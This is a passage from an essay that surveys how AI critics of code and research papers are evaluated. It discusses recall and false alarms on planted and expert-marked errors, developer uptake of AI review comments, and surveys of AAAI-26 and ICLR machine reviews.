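All these results rest on the assumption that people who catch more bugs also judge answers better. The researchers tried to test this directly in an experiment described in the paper's appendix. They took difficult competition programming problems, for which a suite of tests can establish whether a program is correct. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and paired solutions that passed the tests with solutions that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program in each pair and couldn't run the code. Some contractors saw a critique of each program.

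The critiques made no significant difference to accuracy, which fell steeply as the problems got harder, with or without them. McAleese and colleagues call the results "broadly negative" and suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage. They had to sample many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but they sampled only one critique of each program, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. They also used an early critic without the search step, so we can't infer from this result how the final CriticGPT would have done.

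If the critic missed the bugs in the failing competition programs, its recall on them was low too, so the experiment doesn't show readers choosing wrongly after a critic has found the bugs. It does show how poorly recall can carry over from one set of bugs to another. Contractors planted one set by altering everyday programs, and a person had to be able to think of each bug and explain it. The other set came from a model's best attempts at competition problems it could barely solve.

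The test also included something that the evaluations on planted and natural bugs lacked, namely correct programs. Suppose a reader can't check the critic's claims and simply trusts any report of a serious bug. Let r be the share of failing programs in which the critic reports one, and f the share of correct programs in which it does. If the reader guesses whenever the critic reports a serious bug in both programs or in neither, the reader picks the correct program with probability

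1/2 + (r − f) / 2

If a critic reports a serious bug in 80% of failing programs and 60% of correct ones, its report would raise this reader's estimate of the chance that a program fails from 50% to only about 60%. If it reported a serious bug in 80% of both, its reports would not help. An evaluation in which every program has a bug can estimate r but not f. The question about fake problems roughly indicates how often a critic invents flaws, but not how often it would lead someone to reject a correct program.

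Much stronger models still have trouble with wrong programs that look right. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those failed stricter tests. Unlike the contractors in the competition experiment, the models could run the code. At the highest effort setting tested, they still accepted 45% (Opus), 49% (Sonnet) and 51% (Haiku) of the wrong changes. Across all models and settings, they rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews.

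Yet some of the 55 changes may not have been wrong. For 32 of them, the task description may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so a model that accepted such a change may have read the task correctly. When researchers use tests to judge critiques of code, someone still has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

### Do programmers act on the comments?

Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI later deployed a reviewer that can read a whole code base and run programs. Its usefulness in everyday work can be measured by whether programmers change their code after it comments. This measure needs no planted bugs or paid raters, and it reflects the judgement of people who know what the code is for.

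Other companies use this measure too. Yarger and Rogal (2026), in *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*, write that they judged their tool by whether engineers changed their code, not by whether it found things. But there is no common definition of acting on a comment. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) notes that industrial studies differ mainly in the outcome they treat as evidence of usefulness. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), about a tool at Google, estimates from later versions of the code whether developers resolved each comment. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study at the appliance maker Beko, uses labels attached to the comments. Uber publishes a figure for comments "addressed".

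Two studies looked at public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI tools and counted those in discussions that someone had marked as resolved. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, counting a comment only if it made a specific suggestion and a language model found at least one of its suggestions carried out in the final code.

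| Source | What counts as acting on a comment | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* | Later changes resolve the comment (estimate) | about 40% |
| Uber | The comment is "addressed" | over 65% |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | The comment has the label "resolved" | 73.8% |
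| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the tool |
| Sun and colleagues | The final code carries out a specific suggestion | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool |

Differences in definitions and in tools probably each explain part of this spread. Sun and colleagues studied early tools, many of which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They also applied their test to comments by human reviewers in the same projects over the same period, and found that 60% led to changes. This baseline makes the tools' percentage more informative, although programmers may also follow a colleague's advice because the colleague can block their code from being merged.

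A review comment can appear resolved while the fault it describes remains. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity below 1 but accepts −3. After a reviewer complains, the programmer reformats the line, which makes the comment look out of date without fixing the fault. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Alenezi constructed 441 histories of this kind. A rule that treated a complaint as resolved once the relevant lines had changed was wrong in 460 of the 631 checks where the fault was still there. Alenezi deliberately included such misleading changes in the histories, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

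Developers also sometimes accept a comment that is never marked as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to an AI comment but nobody had marked it as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment. In 67, the developer rejected it as incorrect, and in 112 the developer explained that the code was intentional. The last group is hard to score, because a comment can describe the code accurately and still be useless to someone who chose that design.

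Programmers are also more likely to act on comments that are easy to act on. In the same study, the strongest predictor of whether a comment was resolved was whether it included replacement code that the programmer could apply directly. Copilot had the highest resolution rate of the three tools, but only 18% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 88% for Cursor and 89% for Codex. Ranking the tools by resolution rate would put Copilot first, even though most of its comments were about matters such as documentation and alternative ways of writing the code.

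This becomes a bigger problem when a company optimises for the rate. The software company Atlassian treats the share of comments that lead to code changes as its main measure of success, and uses a model to select the comments most likely to raise it. This filter should remove false alarms, but it could also remove a comment about a serious flaw that would take a week to fix and keep one about a misspelt variable name.

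Programmers at OpenAI often make the changes with the help of Codex, the same underlying model that wrote the comment. A person who passes a comment to a coding agent and accepts the result may never have judged whether the comment was right. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers acted on 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and 53% of comments on changes written by people. The comments on Codex's code may have been worse, or people may have taken less care over code they hadn't written.

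Direct opinions don't establish how useful the comments are, partly because the people who respond are a selected group. Over 80% of reactions to the OpenAI reviewer's comments were positive, and Uber's engineers marked 75% of its tool's comments as useful. At Google, only about 10% of the tool's comments in code review received any explicit feedback. At Beko, developers resolved nearly three quarters of the comments, but most of those surveyed saw only a minor improvement in code quality.

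Most importantly, uptake doesn't account for the bugs that a reviewer misses. A reviewer that made one correct comment a month would have perfect uptake but be nearly useless. Uptake is closer to precision, with the programmer deciding which comments are valid, while McAleese and colleagues' main measure was closer to recall.

Some researchers therefore study what happens to the code after review. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that projects accepted 45.2% of changes that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. This difference is weak evidence of the quality of the comments, because people may not bother to review a change that they don't intend to accept.

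Bugs that surface later are a better guide. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer accepted changes that later need a bug fix, but they give no numbers. A company could collect these numbers by tracing each later bug to the change that introduced it, as Yang and colleagues did, and checking whether the change's reviewer had commented on the fault at the time. The count would still leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

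## Planted and expert-marked errors in research papers and long solutions

Researchers have also used known errors to test critiques of texts much longer than the programs that CriticGPT reviewed. Research papers are harder to work with than programs because nobody can run a paper to confirm that an edit has introduced an error, and the paper probably already contains unrecorded faults. For two test sets, SPECS and FLAWS, language models planted errors in published papers. For a third, FindTheFlaws, experts wrote, checked or marked errors in long solutions to difficult problems.

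### Planting an error in a paper

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe SPECS, which they built to test the system that wrote machine reviews for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The name stands for five kinds of error:

- Story: the problem the paper sets out to solve and what it claims to contribute.
- Presentation: clarity and organisation.
- Evaluations: the experiments, for example a missing comparison with an existing method.
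- Correctness: equations, proofs and algorithms.
- Significance: how the work relates to earlier research.

The researchers took 120 papers from the previous year's conference whose LaTeX source (the files compiled into a PDF) was public. GPT-5.4 read the source and proposed edits that would each introduce one error. For each edit, it had to give the original passage with its file name and line numbers, the altered passage, and a reason why a reviewer should catch the error. The researchers accepted an edit only if the original passage was at the stated location and the edited paper compiled. This gave them 783 ordinary-looking PDFs, each with one planted error.

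They then obtained two reviews of each PDF, one from a single prompt and one from the full conference system. In the full system, GPT-5 works through five stages, one for each kind of error, and can run code or search the web in some of them. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. A model judge credited a review only if it explicitly named the planted error and contained a passage that matched the altered text.

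| Kind of error | Planted errors | Single prompt | Stage for that kind | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system clearly finds more planted errors than the single prompt does, but it is less clear how many of the 36% it misses are worth raising. Two people read a sample of 35 planted errors and agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to raise and nine were too minor to mention. They disagreed about the other four. If the sample is typical, a critic that found every serious error and ignored the rest would have a recall of about 63%, almost the same as the full system's. The sample is small, so the share of serious errors could be under half or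 over three quarters.

The minor errors may also explain the drop in the significance row, where the final review left out some errors that the significance stage had found. The two readers considered only three of the seven significance errors in their sample worth raising, so some of the omissions may have been justified.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains only errors meant to undermine a paper's main claims. It started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed a paper's claims and wrote one error for each claim, changing several passages when necessary to make the error look consistent.

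Two filters removed most of these errors. First, a fresh copy of the model that wrote an error judged whether other models would find it easily. The researchers then gave that copy the altered paper, told it that someone had broken a claim, and discarded any error it located. After these filters and some technical failures, 5% of GPT 5's errors and 32% of Gemini's remained. The researchers kept one error per paper from each model, for a total of 713, with 448 by Gemini and 265 by GPT 5. As with the bugs planted for CriticGPT, this selection favours errors that models miss, so low scores on FLAWS partly reflect the filtering.

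### What counts as locating the error

In FLAWS, the critic doesn't write a full review. It returns up to ten excerpts from the paper, starting with the one it considers most seriously wrong. Xi and colleagues compare each excerpt with a list of reference passages, using the formula

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one text into the other) / (words in the longer text)

The formula is also applied to runs of whole sentences within either text, in case the critic quoted more or less than the reference passage. The critic gets credit if any excerpt scores above 0.5, or if a model judge decides that an excerpt and a reference passage are the same part of the paper.

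GPT 5 located 39.1% of the errors with up to ten excerpts, the best result of the five models tested, but only 9.0% with its first excerpt alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, locating 19.8% with up to ten excerpts, but it usually offered only four, while GPT 5 usually offered nine. Much stronger models have come out since.

This rule checks whether the critic pointed at the right place and ignores its explanation of what is wrong there. One of the papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. In the original, a bid doubled a reviewer's score for a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed this to a bonus of 0.1, which is too small to support the claim that colluders get assigned up to 30% of each other's papers. Grok 4 earned credit because its sixth excerpt was the sentence with the altered formula (similarity 0.62). It would have earned the same credit for a mistaken complaint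 about that sentence.

The reference passages for this error also include sentences that Gemini didn't alter, such as those reporting the 30% figure. Xi and colleagues included those sentences because the altered formula no longer supports them. But a critic that quoted the paper's headline result and criticized it for an unrelated reason would also get credit.

How often this happens is uncertain. In an early trial on 190 cases, only 68% of the credits agreed with a manual check. In a later trial, 91% did (62 of 68). But that trial excluded the 32 cases in which two human annotators disagreed about whether the model had found the error, which are probably the cases where a loose rule goes wrong most often.

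The rule in SPECS is stricter because the review has to name the error itself. Two people checked 40 of the judge's decisions and agreed that 39 were correct. An easy further check for both test sets would be to give the critic the original paper and score its output against the error planted in the altered version. Any credit would be a mistake, and the share of papers that received credit would show how much of the measured recall came from vague or lucky remarks.

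### Errors marked by experts

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, relied much more on human experts, whose role varied by field:

- Medicine: GPT-4 answered exam questions chosen so that it got most of them wrong, and clinicians explained its mistakes.
- Science: GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to very hard questions. Specialists, most of them with PhDs, rewrote most of the drafts so that the errors could fool a non-expert, and marked the first wrong step.
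- Mathematics and related subjects: GPT-4 put an error into a solution written by an expert, and the researchers checked and corrected the result.
- Code: programmers looked for faults in arguments by GPT-4 about whether a program worked.
- Law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language): two or three experts marked each sentence of arguments written by GPT models. The tests use only sentences on which enough of them agreed.

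A critic reads a solution, gives a verdict and explains any errors. A model judge then compares the critic's explanation with the expert's and gives credit only if both explicitly mention the same errors. In science and mathematics, the critic has to name the first error. A later version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives the best model's result in each field.

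| Field | Best model names the expert's error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Science | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3 with the correct solution to hand) |
| Mathematics | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3 with the correct solution to hand) |
| Code, argument with a wrong verdict | 76.8% | 59.6% (second programmer) |
| Code, argument with a right verdict but wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% (second programmer) |
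| Law | 81.9% | 58.7% (one lawyer) |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

The models appear to beat human experts in several fields, most clearly in medicine. But the two clinicians who marked the medical answers agreed on the answer to only 52% of the test questions, so a third clinician's low score partly reflects disagreement among clinicians. In the second code row, usually only one of the two programmers had noticed any fault in the argument, which makes the reference flaws less certain.

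As with summaries, a model could often tell that a solution was wrong without naming the right error. In the first version of the tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed science solutions but named the marked error in only 53%. The matching rule may account for some of this gap, because one false step can cause several later ones and people can disagree about which came first. o3 often chose a different first error than the expert did, even when it could compare the flawed solution with the correct one.

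### False alarms

Recall measures only whether a review finds the planted error. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* and *FLAWS* do not score a review's other points, which could be real faults in the original paper, nitpicks or invented problems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which also uses errors planted by models, explains that telling these apart requires expert annotation.

The number of unchecked points can be large. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several models and two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, but it made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. The tool with the fewest comments, 125, found 30 errors. Systems that commented more generally found more errors. Without knowing how many of the comments were true, one can't tell whether GPT-5.5 was the best reviewer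 or simply made the most comments.

FLAWS limits a critic to ten excerpts, which prevents it from quoting the whole paper, but there is no penalty for using all ten. For SPECS, the conference system's self-critique stage removes unsupported claims, and Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and reviewers about mistakes in the system's reviews of real submissions. Neither the self-critique stage nor the survey provides a false-alarm rate for the reviews that produced the 64%.

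FindTheFlaws is a better test because it includes solutions that experts consider correct. In science, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 96% of the flawed solutions and GPT-4o rejected 75%, but Claude also rejected 62% of the correct ones, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. Claude would have looked far better than GPT-4o on a test containing only flawed solutions, although overall its verdicts were right 67% of the time and GPT-4o's were right 70% of the time.

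Nobody can certify a whole research paper as free of faults. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had AI reviewers assess both the altered papers and the clean versions their authors had posted. Models, aided by calculation software, then judged whether each objection to a clean version was true.

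For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false. But across the stronger systems, 30% of objections to the mathematics were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. Authors should therefore trust a machine review's complaints about equations less than its complaints about inconsistencies in the text.

These rates are probably too favourable. The researchers first excluded low-confidence objections and those open to interpretation. They then counted an objection as false only if it was clearly false, so accurate but trivial objections did not count as false alarms. Models also made all the decisions about false alarms, and no human checked them. A rate can also be misleading without the underlying count. On the machine-learning papers, a longer prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13% because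 it made about half as many objections in total.

### Errors written by models

A model that plants errors may favour the kinds that models detect. High recall would then overstate how well critics find the errors that human experts care about. SPECS could have this problem because one OpenAI model planted the errors and another wrote the full system's reviews. The human check showed that many of the errors mattered, but it did not establish whether they resembled researchers' mistakes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* acknowledges that its planted errors may not be typical either, although a manual audit found 82.5% of them valid.

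Xi and colleagues used GPT 5 and Gemini to plant errors and, when ranking critics, excluded each model's results on the errors it had planted. GPT 5 located 30.9% of its own errors and 44.0% of Gemini's, and the other four models also did worse on GPT 5's errors than on Gemini's. So there is no sign that having planted the errors helped GPT 5 find them, although the filter had already removed the errors that GPT 5 could find most easily.

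Zubeldia and colleagues' results are more informative because the team didn't filter errors in this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in their machine-learning papers, yet with the longer prompt it found only 51% of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 found 72% and GPT-5.5 found 81%. So it seems unlikely that a model has a large advantage in finding errors it planted. But all these models learned from similar text, and comparing them with one another can't reveal a bias they share.

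Testing for a shared bias requires errors from another source. The medical part of FindTheFlaws contains mistakes GPT-4 made while trying to answer correctly, and specialists rewrote most of the flawed science solutions. Recchia and colleagues still warn that the dataset's errors may differ from those of a model trained to deceive or to win debates. The dataset contains no mistakes that scientists made in their own papers.

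Litvak's results suggest that planted errors can easily under-represent omissions. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, which were written with Claude's help, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it. All seven errors that no system found were deletions. One of them removed, among other text, a statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant, which helps readers judge whether they had picked out favourable results. Nobody knows how common such omissions are in real papers, so a critic's overall recall depends partly on how many the test's designers decide to include.

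## The AAAI-26 pilot: what authors and reviewers say about machine reviews

The system that found 64% of the planted errors in SPECS also reviewed real submissions to AAAI-26. Nobody had a list of the flaws in those papers, so Biswas and colleagues asked the reviews' readers what they thought.

### One machine review for every paper

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In the first, each of the 22,977 papers in full review got at least two human reviews and one machine review. Senior committee members then rejected some papers. The rest got more human reviews, and their authors could respond before the final decision. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) explains that the machine review was clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. The system wrote all the machine reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

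Authors and committee members could fill out a questionnaire about each review, human or machine. They rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025), the survey was anonymous and unpaid, and did not affect decisions about papers. It received 5,834 responses.

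Nine criteria applied to both kinds of review. The table gives the difference in average rating for eight of them, with a minus sign where machine reviews did worse. Machine reviews also did better on the ninth, but by less than on any of the five criteria where the table shows them ahead.

| Criterion | Machine reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Accurately identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
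| Raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests useful changes to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests useful changes to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

Respondents thought that the machine reviews caught more real errors but also contained more nitpicks and mistakes. McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off in critiques of code. The AAAI-26 ratings don't measure how many more of each there were, because a difference of 0.67 in average agreement could correspond to one extra error per review or to five.

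Of the respondents, 53.9% found the machine reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the machine review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Authors split almost evenly on whether the machine reviews raised important points that the human reviews left out.

In the written comments, the most common complaint was that machine reviews judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly. AAAI's machine reviews had no scores to test this with, but reviews at ICLR, another large AI conference, include them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) covers 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 that had both human and AI-written reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about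 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This is weak evidence that the human scores were better, because the people who decided on acceptance could see the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more.

Many people called the machine reviews useful, but only 13.8% of AAAI's committee respondents agreed that the machine review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. The low figure may partly reflect timing, because most of these respondents read the machine review late. Under AAAI's instructions, reviewers could see it only after a first-phase rejection or once the authors were responding to the reviews. Senior members could read it immediately, but they gave only 129 of the 1,434 committee responses about machine reviews. A review can also help authors improve a paper without changing anyone's opinion of whether to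 accept it. To interpret the 13.8%, one would need to know how often a colleague's review changes a reviewer's mind.

### Who filled in the questionnaires

Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about machine reviews. The table pools all respondents, so its differences partly reflect differences between authors and committee members. If each group rated human and machine reviews equally, but authors scored both kinds half a point lower than committee members did, machine reviews would still lead by 0.18 points in the pooled results. Biswas and colleagues also compared ratings within each group, which avoids this problem, and found larger differences between the two kinds of review among authors than among committee members.

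The 2,009 responses about machine reviews cover at most 9% of those reviews, and authors' responses cover at most 2.5%. People with strong feelings are probably more likely to fill in an optional form, and their reasons may differ between human and machine reviews. If many authors responded because they were angry about a careless human review that recommended rejection, the human reviews in the survey would be worse than the typical human review. AI enthusiasts may also have been especially keen to rate the machine reviews.

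All nine differences are statistically significant at the 1% level, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a large sample doesn't correct for self-selection among respondents or for biases they share.

### People prefer longer and more favourable reviews

*Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) measured two such biases at NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference. Volunteers rated the overall quality of reviews from 1 to 7 and four narrower criteria from −2 to 2, the same scale as in the AAAI survey.

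To test the effect of length, the researchers padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 people who had not handled these papers to rate either an original or a padded review. The originals scored an average of 3.73 for quality, and the padded versions 4.29. Meta-reviewers, the senior people who oversee other reviewers, also preferred the padded reviews, though by a smaller margin of 0.39.

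Padding had its largest effect on ratings of whether a review covered everything it should, which rose by 0.83. Machine reviews at AAAI led on thoroughness by only 0.48, so length alone could explain that lead, although the two statements are worded differently. Some AAAI respondents complained that the machine reviews were too long, so length may have lowered their ratings on other criteria. Length is a less plausible explanation for the lead on finding technical errors, because padding added only 0.31 to the rating for the closest NeurIPS criterion, whether a review supported its judgements well.

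Authors also rate reviews more highly when they recommend acceptance. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, rated by the same author, where one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. They kept only pairs in which the two reviews were similar in length and had been rated about equally good by people other than the authors. Across the 418 pairs, authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. On the four narrower criteria, the gap was between 0.97 and 1.28 points, larger than any difference in the AAAI survey.

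This matters for the AAAI results because the machine reviews made no recommendation. An author could resent a human reviewer for recommending rejection but had no such reason to resent the machine, which may be why authors favoured machine reviews more strongly than committee members did. Biswas and colleagues found that authors rated the machine reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected. Disappointment about rejection therefore can't be the whole explanation, though an accepted paper may still have had a hostile human reviewer.

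The committee's ratings are better evidence on this point, because at NeurIPS people other than the authors showed no strong tendency to rate favourable reviews more highly. But committee members may share the preference for longer reviews.

Evaluators at NeurIPS also often disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better in 28% to 32% of cases, excluding ties. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.4. This is a little lower than the 0.5 for OpenAI's labellers comparing critiques of summaries, and similar to the agreement between people who review papers.

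To find out where the variation came from, Goldberg and colleagues fitted a simple model:

score = quality of the review + leniency of the evaluator + noise

If the variance of quality is set to 1, the variance of leniency is about 0.45 for most evaluators and 0.78 for authors, and the variance of the noise is 1.47. Quality therefore accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.78 + 1.47), or 31%, of the variance in scores when a single author rates a review, and about 34% when a single evaluator of another kind does.

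One person's rating is a poor measure of a review's quality. Averaging thousands of ratings removes most of the noise, which is why the AAAI survey could detect small differences between human and machine reviews. But in this model, "quality" means whatever evaluators agree on, so if they all like long reviews, length counts as part of quality.

### Knowing that a machine wrote the review

AAAI respondents knew which review came from the machine, and experiments in education suggest that this knowledge lowers ratings. In one, Mertens and colleagues showed teachers machine-written feedback with randomly assigned labels, and 73% preferred the message labelled as a teacher's.

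Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, removed the labels. They gave each of 273 trainee teachers one piece of feedback on a learning goal for a mathematics lesson and asked them to guess whether an expert, another student or a language model had written it. The trainees recognised the model's feedback only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing among three options. They rated it more highly when they thought a person had written it. This could be because people attribute feedback they like to a human, but Mertens and colleagues assigned their labels at random, which rules out this explanation for the 73%.

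If AAAI respondents had the same bias, the survey understates how good the machine reviews were. But they may not have, since most were AI researchers and 57.8% said they had expected the machine reviews to be useful. Some may also have judged the machine reviews by a lower standard than human ones. More than half agreed that the review showed capabilities beyond what they had expected from AI, but a review could exceed those expectations and still be worse than a good human review.

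A conference that promises to label its machine reviews can't hide the label from authors, but researchers could later remove the labels and recommendations, match the reviews for length, and ask experts with no stake in the papers to rate them. AAAI is repeating the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system. The machine reviews are again identifiable and without recommendations, so another survey of participants could have the same biases.

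### Do reviewers act on a machine's comments?

Such biases may affect how people rate a critique more than how they use it. In the experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, participants' beliefs about who wrote the feedback affected their ratings but had no measurable effect on how much of it they used when revising the learning goal.

A much larger experiment at ICLR 2025 used a language model to criticise human reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive comments from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the submitted paper, and unprofessional remarks. It typically posted three or four comments about an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, and only the reviewer and the conference's organisers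 could see them. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the comments.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison is slightly biased in the comments' favour, since it excludes reviews that were selected for comments but received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they would have revised 22.4% of all selected reviews, 13 percentage points more than in the control group. The comments clearly caused many revisions, but reviewers left most reviews unchanged. They acted on about 18% of the individual comments, by a language model's count.

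Reviewers sometimes take up a comment without much thought. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Another had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. When the system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The reviewer may have wanted to know this all along, or may have been replacing a demand the authors had already met with a new one.

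To check whether the revisions were improvements, two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which version was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the comments, so the figure doesn't apply to all revisions.

Length could have influenced this result too, because reviewers who revised after receiving comments added an average of 80 words. The two researchers didn't know which version came first, but they could see which was longer. Length seems unlikely to explain all of the 89%. In Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, almost 500 words of padding gave a review only a 64% chance of outscoring the original, counting a tie as half a win. But those evaluators saw only one version each, and a small difference is easier to notice side by side.

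The more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with revisions made without comments. Reviewers in the control group revised 2,103 reviews, and blinded readers might well have preferred most of those revisions too. Rating them in the same way would have shown how much the comments themselves improved the revisions.

Effects on the rest of the process were small. Authors wrote 6% longer responses to reviews selected for comments. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, though authors may also have had more requests to answer. Of the papers with at least one selected review, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

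In a separate survey, reviewers at the same conference reported revising their reviews at about twice the rate in the conference's records. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the comments and were recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers. Of these, 78.4% said they had intended to revise and 56.9% said they had done so. Volunteers may have been unusually receptive to the comments, or may have misremembered. The two rates also count different things, because a reviewer who received comments on four reviews and revised one could truthfully answer yes.

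The same 51 people rated the comments' usefulness at 4.24 out of 7, not significantly different from the neutral midpoint of 4. Even so, more than half of them reported changing a review after reading the comments. Those who explained their changes had mostly added detail or clarified their wording, and one noted that the decision on the paper stayed the same.

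## Forty-five scientists compare machine and human reviews of Nature-family papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge reviews one criticism at a time. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human reviewers and three AI models had made of 82 papers. The AAAI-26 survey asked people for their impression of a whole review, which can be good even if several points are false.

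Many earlier studies only checked whether a model's verdict on a paper matched the human one. Verdicts are an unreliable standard because people often disagree about them. In two experiments at NeurIPS, two committees independently reviewed the same papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two reviewers can also reach the same verdict while identifying entirely different problems.

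The papers range from particle physics to neurology and appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. Each paper's original peer reviews and pre-review manuscript are public, so the models could review the same text as the human reviewers. The researchers took the first-round reviews by up to three people per paper and split them into separate points, following the reviewers' own bullets, numbering or paragraphs.

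The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which much stronger models have since replaced. Each could read the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. The prompt limited each review to five significant problems and included a warning that experts would check every claim.

### Correct, significant and supported

The scientists, who worked in the fields of the papers they assessed, answered up to three questions about each point:

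1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? They had to answer no if they had even a slight doubt about any part of it.
2. If so, is it significant? They could call it significant, marginally significant (worth keeping in the review, such as a typo) or not significant (better left out).
3. If it is at least marginally significant, is there enough evidence or reasoning to support it?

In the earlier median-function example, critique A's invented flaw would fail the first question, on correctness, and its nitpick would fail the second, on significance. Only the complaint about even-length lists would reach the third, on evidence, and a list for which the function returns the wrong median would be enough to support it. The share of points that are correct, fully significant and well supported is a strict form of precision.

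After rating the points, each scientist chose the best and worst human review of the paper. The table gives averages over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct points (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
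| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

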